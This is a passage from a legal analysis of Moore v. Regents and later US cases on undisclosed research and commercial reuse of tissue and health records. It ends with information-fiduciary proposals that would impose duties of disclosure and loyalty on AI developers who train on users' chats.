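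The court gave no test for telling a trivial interest from a material one. Giuffrida gives the example of a doctor who owns a few publicly traded shares in the company that will patent the results, and expects that courts will have to settle such questions case by case. Guise (1991), in *Expansion of the Scope of Disclosure Required under the Informed Consent Doctrine*, reads the decision as requiring doctors to disclose any interest that gives them conflicting loyalties. This reading is close to the court's own reasoning, provided that the conflict is large enough to matter to a reasonable patient. The test of materiality is objective, so Giuffrida goes too far in suggesting at one point that the patient's own belief about what would sway the doctor decides the matter.

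In note 10, the court wrote that "fiduciary" in this context means only that a doctor must tell the patient every material fact, and that the doctor does not also become a financial adviser. Doctors must reveal a commercial interest because it may affect their judgment, not because they have to protect the patient's chance of making money. Golde would have had to tell Moore that he expected to profit from the cells, but not to help Moore negotiate a share. The court imposed a duty of disclosure here without a full duty of loyalty.

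Because the Regents, Quan, Genetics Institute and Sandoz were not physicians, the court held that they had no fiduciary relationship with Moore and no duty to obtain his informed consent. They could be liable only through Golde, for example under the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. The court did not decide whether the university was liable under that rule. It allowed Moore to rewrite his claims against all four, but called his existing allegations about their links to Golde "egregious examples of generic boilerplate".

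The court was less clear about whether a patient may accept the treatment and refuse the research. It said that a fully informed patient can always decline treatment by a doctor whose research plans the patient disapproves of, but someone who needs an operation soon may then have to look for another surgeon. The court also suggested that patients might keep "some limited right" to control the use of removed cells, and saw no need to read California law as permitting scientific use against a patient's expressed wish. It went no further because it thought the disclosure claims already protected any such right. Giuffrida asks whether a doctor may end treatment if the patient refuses the research, which the court did not address. For a patient with few alternatives, the value of disclosure depends heavily on the answer.

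### Why the court rejected the property claim

Conversion is the civil wrong of treating another person's property as one's own. It developed from disputes in which someone found lost goods and kept or sold them. Moore argued that he still owned his cells after the operation, that he had never agreed to their commercial use, and that he therefore had a stake in every product made from them.

The court doubted that Moore still owned his cells after they were removed. It found no earlier case that recognised such a claim. A California health law required the safe disposal of human tissue after scientific use, which left a patient with few of an owner's usual powers. The court also considered the patented cell line distinct from the cells in Moore's body, because patents reward human invention, not the discovery of natural materials. Moore compared his claim to famous people's right to control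 the commercial use of their likeness. The justices replied that lymphokines and the genes for them are the same in everyone, so they were no more unique to Moore than the number of vertebrae in his spine.

Broussard answered that the law protects ordinary property as well as unique property. Justice Stanley Mosk, who dissented, noted that owners often face limits on what they may do with their property, such as zoning rules for land, and still own it. He argued that Moore could at least have contracted with companies to develop the cells, as the defendants did. The majority said it was not holding that removed cells can never be property. It concluded that Moore was asking the court to extend the law, and then considered whether doing so would be wise.

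The court's main objection to the conversion claim was that conversion is a strict liability wrong, so people can be liable even if they acted in good faith. Researchers routinely copied cell lines and passed them on, usually free of charge, and tissue repositories answered tens of thousands of requests for samples a year. Since 1984, researchers anywhere could have obtained the line made from Moore's cells through one such repository. If Moore still owned the cells, he could sue scientists who had never heard of him. The court feared that each sample would become "a ticket in a litigation lottery" and that companies would not invest in products with uncertain ownership. It also thought the legislature was better placed to make such a large change.

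The majority thought a disclosure claim struck a fairer balance. It makes a doctor who doesn't disclose a conflict of interest liable, but not a distant scientist who had no reason to suspect a problem, and it lets a patient who knows of the conflict go elsewhere.

Mosk and Broussard thought the majority had exaggerated the danger. Mosk proposed attaching a record of the patient's consent to each sample so that researchers could check it. The majority replied that courts sometimes find consent forms invalid, and that nobody could now collect waivers for the thousands of samples already in repositories. This reply is good for old samples but weaker for new ones, since careful records would prevent many disputes, though not all.

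Broussard argued that doctors rarely conceal the known value of a patient's cells, so few samples would carry any risk of liability. He added that an innocent researcher who had to pay would keep the value of their own work. He also asked why fear for innocent researchers should protect people who had allegedly deceived the patient themselves. The majority answered that Moore did not need a property claim against Golde because he could already sue him for failing to disclose. Its refusal to extend conversion therefore depends partly on whether a disclosure claim is an adequate remedy for patients.

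### Mosk's case that disclosure is not enough

Mosk agreed with the rest of the Supreme Court of California that doctors must disclose such interests, but he called the remedy "largely illusory" and gave three reasons.

#### Proving that silence caused harm

*Cobbs* allows damages only if both the patient and a reasonably prudent person in the same position would have refused the procedure after full disclosure. Mosk thought no jury would believe that a leukemia patient with a grossly enlarged spleen would have refused an operation that saved or at least prolonged his life. He therefore called the threat of a lawsuit "largely a paper tiger".

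Mosk was probably right about the operation itself. The Los Angeles Times reported that surgeons feared Moore's spleen might burst, that his blood returned to normal within days of the spleen's removal, and that the disease stayed in remission until 1996. Hardly anyone would have turned down the operation because the surgeons' colleague wanted to study the spleen. The better the medical reason for a procedure, the less a patient can recover for a doctor's silence about a research interest, even though the court held that a medical reason does not excuse the silence.

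Broussard replied that Moore had also complained about the later visits. If Golde took those samples only for research, he argued, a reasonable person would very likely have refused to fly from Seattle for them. Broussard also argued that the usual test should not apply to a hidden conflict of interest. The patient should only have to show that the silence caused some legally compensable harm, he said, and in a suitable case could also win punitive damages.

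The point about the later visits is convincing, but it depends on Moore's unusual allegation that the visits had no medical purpose. It would not help a patient whose doctor profited from tissue removed in an operation the patient needed anyway. Broussard's more lenient test would help that patient more, but no other justice joined his opinion. The majority did not say how the causation test would apply to a conflict of interest, or what damages Moore could recover. It said only that he could still sue for any injury to his right to make an informed decision, which left Mosk's objection on this point largely unanswered.

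Giuffrida, who shares Mosk's doubts, calls the ruling on consent "somewhat of a Pyrrhic victory". Her note shows that courts need not use the reasonable-person standard. An Oklahoma court rejected it in 1979 because it defeats patients' right to decide for themselves, and a Hawaii court later asked what the actual patient, acting reasonably, would have done. Even these tests would not have helped Moore much with the operation, since he would almost certainly have agreed to it.

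#### A right to refuse but not to share

Mosk's second objection was that disclosure gives patients only a veto. A patient may refuse, he wrote, but "cannot say yes and expect to share in the proceeds". He thought it unfair that the university, the companies and Golde could profit from a cell line that could not have existed without Moore.

The majority did not argue that disclosure would give patients a share of the profits. It called Moore's hoped-for profits "a highly theoretical windfall" and attributed the cell line's value to the researchers' inventive work. That answer is enough if the duty exists only to protect medical decisions from a doctor's other interests. If the duty is also meant to prevent people from profiting unfairly at a patient's expense, disclosure only partly achieves its purpose. Patients who know about the doctor's plans could ask for payment in return for consent,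 but seriously ill people are in a poor position to bargain, and under note 10 the doctor has no duty to help them bargain.

#### People beyond the patient's reach

Mosk also objected that the duty binds only the treating doctor, although others may have done more to exploit the tissue and earned more from it. He listed researchers who are not physicians, doctors who do not treat the patient, employers, and companies that buy access.

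The majority intended this result for innocent researchers, but its reasoning does not fit all the defendants. According to Moore, Quan helped arrange to collect the spleen before the operation, and the companies paid for access while Golde was still taking samples. The majority partly answered this in note 12, observing that Moore had not specifically alleged that anyone except Golde knew the disclosure was inadequate. Moore could try to correct that fault in his complaint, but he would still have to prove that the others were legally responsible for Golde's conduct, and the size of their profits would not be enough.

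#### Taking back the profits

Giuffrida suggests a constructive trust, which would meet much of Mosk's criticism. Under this remedy, a court can order fiduciaries who profit improperly from their position to hand the gain to the person they wronged. Moore would have to show only that Golde had a personal interest and did not disclose it before obtaining consent. Golde would then have to justify his conduct, and the court would look at his gain instead of asking what Moore would have decided. Courts have also imposed constructive trusts on non-fiduciaries who received property knowing that someone had obtained it wrongfully, so Moore might have been able to recover from some of the other defendants.

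Note 10 is an obstacle to this remedy. Courts impose constructive trusts on fiduciaries because fiduciaries may not profit at the other party's expense, but the court said there that "fiduciary" in this context meant only a duty to disclose. A judge could reason that Golde's duty was to tell Moore about his interest, and that failing to do so did not make the patent income Moore's. Moore's separate claim for unjust enrichment, which seeks to recover a benefit the other side would unfairly keep, does not depend on the meaning of "fiduciary". The justices did not rule on that claim, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider the objections to his remaining claims.

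## How have later courts treated undisclosed reuse of tissue and medical records?

*Moore* concerned a doctor who was treating the patient. Much secondary use involves no treating doctor, as when a scientist studies donated blood, a company buys cells from a repository, or a hospital sends its records to a software firm. American courts have since heard several suits over such uses.

### Researchers who do not treat the donor

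Canavan disease is a fatal genetic disorder that occurs most often in Ashkenazi Jewish families. In 1987, when there was no test for carriers or for a fetus, a parent named Greenberg asked Reuben Matalon, a research physician in Chicago, to look for the gene. Greenberg and a charity found other affected families, who gave Matalon money and blood, urine and autopsy samples. They also built a confidential registry of the families. Matalon moved to Miami Children's Hospital in 1990, and in 1993 his team isolated the gene.

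The families said they had expected affordable tests and research that stayed in the public domain. Nobody told them that the defendants had applied for a patent on the gene in September 1994. They learned of the patent in November 1998, a year after it was granted, when the hospital began threatening to enforce it against testing centres and charging royalties.

The families and three charities sued on six grounds. A federal trial judge dismissed five of them on the defendants' motions in *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital Research Institute* (Moreno, 2003).

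The informed-consent claim was the closest to *Moore*. The families argued that Matalon should have disclosed the plan to patent the gene and profit from it. The judge rejected this because Moore's doctor had treated him, while Matalon had treated none of the plaintiffs. That follows from the reasoning in *Moore*, since Matalon gave no medical advice that a hidden interest could distort. The patent would surely have mattered to the families' decision about whether to keep giving samples and money, but the duty in *Moore* covers only decisions about treatment.

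The fiduciary claim failed under Florida's test, which requires one side to place its trust in the other and the other to accept it. The families pointed out that Matalon had described the research as a way to find carriers within their own families. The judge did not think this amounted to accepting their trust, and held that a researcher does not become a fiduciary just by taking a donation. This also weakened the claim of fraudulent concealment, since the defendants had no duty to speak without a fiduciary relationship. The judge added that the patent was a public record, which implies that the parents should have searched patent filings to learn what Matalon was doing.

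Under Florida law, someone who receives property for one purpose and uses it for another commits conversion, which is almost the definition of secondary use. The rule did not help the families, because the judge held that people keep no property right in tissue they voluntarily give to research. He relied on *Moore*, although Moore, unlike the families, had not intended to donate anything.

Only the unjust enrichment claim survived. A plaintiff in Florida must show that the defendant knowingly accepted and kept a benefit, and that it would be unfair to keep it without paying. The hospital argued that the families had lost nothing, because they had wanted the gene found and a test developed, and got both. The families said they would never have helped on those terms. Judge Moreno let the claim proceed because the complaint described "more than just a donor-donee relationship", since the families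 had put their own time and money into the search. He also held that owning a valid patent does not rule out unjust enrichment. The parties later settled. Scientists looking for a cure could use the gene without paying royalties, and the hospital continued to license commercial tests.

This claim survived because of how much the Canavan families contributed to the research, which also limits it. Someone who gives one blood sample has contributed much less, and someone who asks a chatbot about a lab report hasn't joined a research effort at all.

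### Can a consent form create the duty?

Two years before *Greenberg*, Maryland's highest court had found that researchers can owe duties to people they do not treat. The Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore, a research institute linked to Johns Hopkins University, had tested how well cheaper ways of dealing with lead paint worked in five groups of 25 houses each. Three groups received partial repairs at different prices. The two control groups were houses already cleared of lead paint and modern houses. Over two years the researchers measured lead in the dust and in the blood of the young children who lived there.

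Viola Hughes signed a consent form for her daughter, Ericka Grimes, in March 1993. Dust tests that month found "hot spots" in their home, but the institute did not tell Hughes until 16 December. By then Ericka's blood lead had risen from under 9 micrograms per decilitre to 32. Hughes sued for negligence, as did the mother of a boy in another study house. The trial courts ended both cases before trial, ruling that the researchers had no legal duty to warn the families.

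*Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (Cathell, 2001) reversed the lower court rulings and found two relevant sources of duty. The first was the consent form, which the court read as a contract. The institute had promised small payments, starting at $5, and the test results. In return, the parents let it into their homes and allowed it to test their children's blood. The second was the relationship between researchers and their subjects. The court held that this is normally a "special relationship", meaning one that gives rise to a duty of care, and that a research agreement can create one. Whether it did in a particular case was for the judge or jury weighing the evidence.

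In *Grimes*, the consent form did not clearly tell parents that the researchers expected some children might take in lead, or that they would use the children's blood to measure how well the repairs had worked. The court held that this made the consent invalid because a subject "is entitled to all material information", even if full disclosure might have made it hard to recruit families. The Maryland court also went further than *Moore* by expecting researchers to keep warning families about new hazards after they had consented.

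The ruling is harder to apply to old conversations. The court was concerned with researchers who recruit healthy people into dangerous conditions, and it contrasted them with those who compile "already extant statistics" about health. Training a model on stored transcripts looks more like compiling statistics. The contract argument may carry over better, since it depends on an exchange of promises, not physical danger. A developer that promises not to train on a user's chats if she turns off a setting has arguably made the same kind of promise. Judge Irma Raker, who agreed with the result, thought the court did not need to decide the contract question, which she said no party had raised.

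The same court later widened the duty. Lexis Legal News (2018) reported that it ruled 4 to 3 for Ashley Partlow, who had suffered lead poisoning as a child while living in a house used for the institute's research. But plaintiffs can still lose at trial even when researchers owe them a duty. In *White v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (Friedman, 2015), Tyron White sued over a separate study of treatment for lead exposure, but the trial court dismissed several of his claims and the jury rejected the others. *Ervin v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (Nazarian, 2018) describes other trial-court judgments in the institute's favour, on claims over the lead poisoning of a child in a clinical trial.

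### Samples given for one study and used in others

William Catalona, a prostate surgeon at Washington University in St. Louis, began collecting tissue and blood for research in 1983. When he moved to Northwestern University in 2003, he wrote to ask the participants to have their samples sent to him. About 6,000 signed a form saying they had entrusted their samples to him. Washington University sued to establish that it owned the collection, which by then held about 100,000 blood samples from more than 28,000 men. Three-quarters of the men were volunteers recruited through the media, not patients of the university's doctors.

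In *Washington University v. Catalona* (Riley, 2007), a federal appeals court agreed with the university, finding from the papers participants had signed that they had given their tissue as a gift. The consent forms used the word "donation", and a brochure described "a free and generous gift" of tissue. Participants had agreed to let other institutions and companies use their samples and to claim no ownership of resulting products. The court also noted that Catalona had regularly ordered old samples destroyed to make room, without asking the men who had given them.

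The court accepted that a gift can come with conditions. The conditions here let participants stop taking part and, under the brochure and some of the forms, have their samples destroyed. Participants could not take the samples back, send them to another researcher, or undo results that researchers had already obtained. A chatbot user who opts out of training is in much the same position.

In *Catalona*, then, the university had disclosed the reuse, at least in broad terms, and the case shows how broad consent helps the party that obtains it. The men had agreed to future studies in general, so they had little basis for objecting when they disliked what happened to their samples. Andrews, who advised in the case and filed a brief supporting Moore in his own case, cites a university email in the notes to *Skin in the Game* (2025). According to the email, Catalona wanted to send a company nearly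 2,000 samples for free, when they should have been worth nearly $100,000 to the university. The two sides disputed who should control the samples, but neither was defending a right of the donors to be paid.

Consent was much less clear in the Havasupai case. Members of the tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon, began giving blood to Arizona State University researchers in 1990. They were worried about diabetes, which was common in the tribe, and thought the research was about it. The written consent was broader, covering the causes of behavioural and medical disorders. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins.

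The tribe and some of its members sued, and the courts mostly dealt with preliminary questions. In 2005, as Andrews notes, a federal judge dismissed some claims and allowed others. In 2008 an Arizona appeals court revived the case after a lower court had ended it over the notice that people must give before suing a public body. In April 2010 the university's governing board settled, agreeing to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe and to return the remaining blood samples.

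No court decided whether the broad form covered the later studies. A judge following *Catalona* might have begun with the words of the form, which would have favoured the university. A judge following *Grimes* could have asked what a reasonable person would have wanted to know before giving blood, which would probably have included the studies of schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. AI developers' requests to use chats to "improve" a service raise the same question of whether broad wording covers a particular later use.

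### Claims against companies that bought the cells

In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins took cells from Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman with cervical cancer, without telling her they would use them for research. The cells kept dividing, and laboratories around the world still use the resulting line, called HeLa. Andrews's notes list one order of the cells from a leading repository at $931. Lacks died in 1951, and any claim against her doctors would be very hard to bring after such a long delay.

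Henrietta Lacks's estate sued Thermo Fisher Scientific, a laboratory supply company, for unjust enrichment in 2021. It argued that the company was still profiting from cells it knew doctors had taken without consent. This claim avoided two difficulties that had defeated other plaintiffs. The estate did not have to show that Thermo Fisher had been Lacks's doctor or had accepted her trust, and it could point to current sales to argue that the wrong was continuing.

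The parties settled after an all-day conference on 31 July 2023, and the court dismissed the case the next day. Andrews writes that the family won the settlement on the ground that the company had been unjustly enriched. The family did claim unjust enrichment in the suit, but no judge ruled that the claim was correct, and the settlement's terms are secret.

Nine days after the dismissal, the estate brought a similar suit against Ultragenyx, a biotechnology company. In May 2024 the federal court in Maryland refused to dismiss it, and Andrews listed the case as ongoing in March 2025. The estate also sued the drug companies Novartis and Viatris in 2024. The Ultragenyx ruling matters more for other plaintiffs than the Thermo Fisher settlement, because it came from a judge and concerned a company that had never dealt with Lacks. The estate's argument depends on what the company knew, so in principle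 it doesn't apply to the unsuspecting researchers whom the majority in *Moore* wanted to protect, although few companies could say they hadn't heard the story of HeLa cells.

### Hospital records used to train a model

The case closest to AI training is Matt Dinerstein's. He was a patient at the University of Chicago's hospital twice in June 2015, for several days each time. Under an agreement signed in December 2016, the university gave Google the records of every adult it had treated between January 2010 and June 2016. Google used them to train models that predict events such as readmission to hospital.

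The university had removed identifying details but left in the dates of service and doctors' free-text notes. The hospital system at the University of California, San Francisco, which also contributed to the research, had included neither. Dinerstein had carried a phone with Google apps during his hospital stays, and he argued that Google could identify patients by matching its location data to the dates in the records. His complaint cited one study that had re-identified 43 percent of patients in a set of records and another that had re-identified 95 percent of adults using data from activity trackers. He did not allege that Google had identified anyone, and the agreement prohibited it from trying.

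The patients in *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020) had received some information about research. The ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois quotes the form that Dinerstein received on admission, which allowed the university to use and share medical information for research that an ethics board had approved and found to carry minimal risk. The form also said that the research might have commercial value and that patients would receive none of it. A separate privacy notice promised that the university would get written permission before selling medical information. As the court described the agreement with Google, the university received no cash, but it did get a perpetual licence to use the trained models for its own non-commercial research.

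Dinerstein sued for breach of contract, consumer fraud, intrusion on his privacy and unjust enrichment, and accused Google of interfering with his contract with the university. He did not sue for breach of fiduciary duty or lack of informed consent, so no judge had to decide whether the reasoning in *Moore* applies to a hospital that supplies training data.

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which means showing a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. Dinerstein argued that a broken promise is itself an injury, even if it causes no further harm. The trial judge, Rebecca Pallmeyer, called this "a close call" but accepted it, relying on an earlier decision in which the appeals court had let a bank enforce a contract without showing any financial loss. She dismissed one of his claims for lack of standing and the others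 because the facts he alleged did not support a valid claim.

The appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2023 but changed the reason to lack of standing. Justia's summary of *Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023) reports that each injury Dinerstein alleged was implausible, not concrete or not imminent, or some combination of these. Bloomberg Law's *Google's AI Health Predictions Project Beats Privacy Challenge* (2023) attributes the outcome to the removal of identifying details from the records.

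The ruling drew criticism because it affects cases beyond privacy. Colorado Lawyer's *Is Modern Standing Doctrine Just Calvinball?* (2024) argues that a business whose partner broke a contract could not sue in federal court without showing a separate financial loss. The objection has some merit, since, as Pallmeyer noted, courts have long awarded token damages for breaches that did no harm. But the rule applies only in federal courts, and state courts set their own rules on who may sue. A dismissal for lack of standing also does not decide whether the defendant did anything wrong.

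*Dinerstein* is discouraging for the woman with the lab report. A developer that removes her name before training could argue that she has suffered no more injury than Dinerstein did. Her best reply would be that a chat transcript is almost all free text, like the doctors' notes that Dinerstein considered the most revealing part of the hospital records. She would still need evidence that someone had identified her or was about to.

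### AI tools that record medical visits

Many doctors now use software that records visits and drafts notes. Patients have begun to sue over it, mostly under recording laws, with little mention of fiduciary duty. In November 2025, a patient, Jose Saucedo, filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group. He alleged that a clinic had recorded his appointment with a tool from the company Abridge without asking him, and that his medical record nevertheless contained a statement that he had agreed.

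California law is suited to such a claim because it prohibits recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone taking part, and it allows $5,000 for each violation without proof of loss. A patient who sues under that statute in state court doesn't need proof of what happened to the recording, which is the kind of proof Dinerstein lacked.

The vendor's right to reuse recordings can matter too. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a wiretapping claim over Google's AI software for customer-service calls. Google argued that it was only a tool of the businesses using the software, like a tape recorder. The judge held that Google could count as a separate listener because it was capable of using the calls to improve its own models, whether or not it had done so. If courts apply that reasoning to medical visits, a vendor whose contract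 and systems prevent it from training on the recordings will be safer legally than one that only promises not to.

The same argument is weaker against a chatbot developer because a person who types a question into ChatGPT is communicating directly with OpenAI's service. There may be no outsider to that conversation, as there is when a software company listens in on a patient talking to her doctor.

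### Who had to disclose, and who won

Most of these rulings came before any trial, so they show what a plaintiff may argue more than what a plaintiff can prove.

| Case | Who reused or studied what | What the courts allowed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Greenberg* (2003) | A researcher and hospital patented a gene found with families' samples | Unjust enrichment | Settlement |
| *Grimes* (2001) | A research institute tested children's blood for lead | Negligence | Sent back for further proceedings |
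| *Catalona* (2007) | A university kept donated samples that donors wanted to move | Nothing for the donors | Judgment for the university |
| Havasupai (2010) | University scientists used blood in further studies | Some claims | Settlement |
| Lacks v. Thermo Fisher (2023) | A company sold products made with a patient's cells | No ruling on the claim | Settlement |
| *Dinerstein* (2023) | A university shared patient records to train Google's models | Nothing | Dismissal for lack of standing |

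In *Moore*, the court imposed a duty to volunteer information on doctors who recommend treatment, and in *Grimes*, the court imposed one on researchers who recruit people into a hazardous study. In both cases, people had to make a decision about their own body or their child's while the other side withheld a relevant fact. The judge in *Greenberg* refused to extend the duty to a researcher who only received samples, but left open the possibility that a researcher might accept a donor's trust in some other way.

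Property claims did worst. Unjust enrichment claims did better because the plaintiff doesn't have to own the material or have a fiduciary relationship with the defendant. Col's *Sharing the Gold with the Mountain*, a student note on payment for health data, treats *Greenberg* as an exception and says that *Moore* had rejected the same claim, but the California court did not rule on it. Col argues more convincingly that one person's health data has little value on its own. The Lacks estate can point to a product made from one woman's cells, whereas a chatbot user would be claiming a share of a model trained on data from millions of people. A class action could combine users' claims, but the court would still have to put a value on the conversations.

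None of the patients, donors or relatives in the table is known to have won a final judgment for damages. The three settlements may reflect the strength of the claims, but also legal costs and bad publicity, and the terms of one are secret. The Havasupai's settlement gave them control over where their samples went next, which the court in *Catalona* refused to the prostate patients.

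## What would the information-fiduciary proposals require?

None of these later cases extended the duty in *Moore* to a company that merely holds people's information. But since 2001, several legal scholars have argued that such companies should owe fiduciary duties because of what they learn about their users. Most of their proposals would go beyond the disclosure rule in *Moore* by restricting what a company may do with the information.

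In a 2026 TeachPrivacy post, Solove traces the information-fiduciary idea to Ian Kerr, who wrote in a Canadian law journal in 2001 that some relationships between online service providers and their users "display all of the constituent elements of a fiduciary relationship". Solove had not read Kerr when he reached a similar view in his 2004 book *The Digital Person*. Kerr thought that some providers already met the existing test for a fiduciary relationship, while Solove wanted the law to develop so that companies would have to treat people "with more care and respect".

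Jack Balkin, a constitutional law professor at Yale, made the idea influential. *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (Balkin, 2014) starts from a fiduciary who manages money or property for another person, then supposes the asset is information instead. Doctors, lawyers and accountants already may not use what they are told to their clients' disadvantage. Online companies receive equally sensitive information but owe users little beyond what they promise in their terms of service, which they often reserve the right to change.

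Haupt (2020), in *Platforms as Trustees*, quotes Balkin's definition of an information fiduciary as a person or business that, because of a relationship with someone, "has taken on special duties with respect to the information they obtain" in that relationship. The definition doesn't specify which relationships create such duties. Balkin (2015), in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, argues that online companies resemble doctors and lawyers in the relevant ways, because they keep their operations secret and encourage users to trust them, and users cannot understand or monitor how the companies will later use their information. He also wanted to show that governments could regulate these companies' use of data without violating the constitutional right to free speech.

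### Care, confidentiality and loyalty

*Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* (Balkin, 2018) sets out three duties. The duties of care and confidentiality require a company to keep personal data secure and to share it only with others who accept similar duties. The duty of loyalty prohibits a company from benefiting itself at its users' expense, and the company must also try to avoid conflicts of interest that would tempt it to do so.

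Balkin illustrated the duties with the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Facebook had let a data scientist, Aleksandr Kogan, collect data through a personality quiz. About 300,000 people logged in to take it, which also gave Kogan data about their Facebook friends, an estimated 87 million people. Kogan was working for Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, which used the data to target political advertisements. In Balkin's view, Facebook breached all three duties because it did not vet Kogan properly or make sure he accepted the same obligations, let others manipulate its users for profit, and did too little to recover the data once it found out.

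For an AI developer, the rule on sharing would extend to the contractors who read chats and the cloud and analytics firms that process them. The developer would have to choose these firms carefully, impose the same duties on them and check what they did.

Balkin would still let companies collect and analyse personal data and sell targeted advertising in return for a free service. He calls this "a perpetual conflict of interest" but doesn't consider it a breach in itself, and he opposes a ban on targeted advertising. He would prohibit companies from manipulating people, meaning exploiting their emotional weaknesses and lack of knowledge in ways that benefit the company and harm them. He also expects social media companies to have more limited duties than doctors or lawyers, because the duties should fit the business and what its customers can reasonably expect.

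### When would a company owe these duties?

Balkin would impose these duties on digital companies of any size whose services make people dependent and vulnerable. By 2020 he had proposed extending them beyond a company's users to anyone whose data it collects, according to the abstract of his essay *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, reproduced in barnoldlaw's blog post *Fiduciaries* (2020). If the woman with the lab report mentioned that her sister has the same symptoms, the developer would also owe duties to the sister, who has never opened the chatbot and would never see a notice in it.

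Richards and Hartzog (2021) propose a more exact test in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*. A company would owe a person a duty of loyalty when it invites trust in a relationship that involves personal information, it controls the person's data and online experience, and the person has exposed vulnerabilities while trusting it not to do harm. A health conversation with a chatbot seems to meet all three conditions, especially if the company has encouraged people to ask about their health.

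In April 2026, Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, argued that Balkin's proposal never took hold in law because digital platforms were a poor fit for it. A platform has no defined purpose of the kind fiduciary law looks for, and its users don't really delegate anything to it or become vulnerable by trusting it. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which encourages exactly this kind of reliance. (Khan and Pozen had already questioned whether the fiduciary model suits platforms at all, and Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replied to them.)

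Marks would have courts consider how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it. How a system presents itself has no real parallel in older technology, since a chatbot's own replies can help create its operator's duty. If a sign-up page states that a chatbot does not give medical advice, but the chatbot then offers to keep track of the woman's health and interpret every new result, a court would presumably consider both. Marks describes a range, from systems that companies sell for roles such as doctor or lawyer to systems that never claim authority but that users treat as authorities anyway. A general chatbot lies somewhere in between, and OpenAI's invitation to connect medical records probably moves ChatGPT closer to the doctor's role.

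The duty would fall on the deployer, which for ChatGPT or Claude is usually also the developer. If a clinic offered its patients a chatbot that ran on another company's model, the clinic would owe the duty under Marks's approach, but the developer might not, even if it trained on the conversations.

In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) bases fiduciary duties mainly on design. If a conversational system is designed to behave like a human adviser, the firms that design and deploy it would owe these duties. Erickson rejects the objection that a chatbot is only a tool, like a hammer, because a chatbot gives guidance on every part of a person's life, adapts to that person and imitates a relationship.

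*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI in August 2026, would impose fiduciary duties on both developers and deployers of AI agents. It defines an agent as a system that carries out tasks of several steps with little supervision, using other software as it goes. The duties would apply only when the agent acts with authority that a user has delegated to it, and only within that task. The model is a 1974 federal law on employee benefits, under which a firm is a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. The proposal would start with sectors such as healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe such duties.

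This proposal would not protect the woman who pasted in her lab report and read the answer, because she delegated nothing. It would have protected her if she had asked an agent to log in to the clinic's website, fetch her results and book a follow-up appointment.

Solove would apply these duties most broadly, to any powerful body that holds personal data, such as a government agency, school or hospital. He thinks the case is especially strong for companies that offer AI for healthcare or therapy. He also suggests that outsiders' liability for breaches of fiduciary duty could extend to companies that buy or scrape data. An AI developer that bought chat logs from another company might then be liable even though it had no relationship with the people who wrote them.

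### Courts, bargains and bills

Marks believes that courts can impose fiduciary duties on deployers without new legislation, because judges have long recognised new fiduciary relationships based on the facts of particular cases. Genasci Smith and colleagues think legislation or regulation is necessary. They explain that agency law requires the person who delegates a task to directly control whoever carries it out, and users do not control developers.

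Their objection concerns only one kind of fiduciary relationship. Demarco (2020), in *Implications of the Data Fiduciary Provision*, notes that New York courts can find fiduciary duties in ordinary commercial dealings, for example when one party relies on the other's superior expertise. *Greenberg* gives a stronger reason for doubt, because the judge required the researcher to have accepted the families' trust, and a developer would point to terms of service in which it declines any such role. Marks answers that companies should not be able to disclaim these duties in standard terms while encouraging people to trust them. Courts would have to accept that argument for this approach to work.

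Balkin and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain suggested in *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* (2016), an article in *The Atlantic*, that companies could volunteer to take on the duties of an information fiduciary. *A Grand Bargain to Protect Digital Privacy* (Balkin, 2016) quotes the proposal's main terms. A company that volunteered would agree to rules on privacy, security and reporting breaches. It would promise not to abuse users' trust and to pass their data only to firms that accepted similar rules. In return, federal law would override many state and local laws for that company, while companies that declined would stay under them.

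The bargain would appeal most to companies that find state law expensive. Users would gain only if the federal rules protected them better than the state laws they replaced, such as California's law on secret recordings. Balkin thought companies might accept the bargain even if the public kept all its privacy rights under state law.

His 2020 proposal put more pressure on companies. It would make online platforms accept fiduciary duties in exchange for their broad legal immunity, which he considers a subsidy. Platforms would also have to work with other companies' applications and let regulators inspect their algorithms. This would probably give the government less leverage over chatbot developers, because the immunity seems to mainly protect firms that carry other people's words, and a chatbot's developer produces the replies itself.

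The Data Care Act, a US Senate bill that borrows the information-fiduciary idea, would impose duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online service providers. According to Congress Docket, it covers entities that collect data over the internet that could reasonably be linked to a particular user or device, which would include AI developers. Providers could not use such data to harm users or take unfair advantage of them, and could generally share it only with parties that adopted the same duties. Congress.wiki's *Data Care Act of 2025* adds that companies could not make users sign away their rights under the law.

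Senator Brian Schatz introduced the current version of the Data Care Act on 18 December 2025 with twelve co-sponsors, none of them Republican (Quiver Quantitative, *Data Care Act of 2025*). The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the same day, and it was still listed there in September 2026 (PolicySoup, *Data Care Act of 2025*). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In 2021, Richards and Hartzog pointed to leading privacy bills from both parties that contained duties of loyalty.

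The New York Privacy Act has changed considerably. The 2019 version published by the New York State Senate required consent to be a "clear affirmative act", which a switch that is on by default would probably not satisfy. The Senate's memo on another earlier version describes a duty of loyalty and a duty to tell consumers, before asking for their consent, about any interest of theirs that may be harmed.

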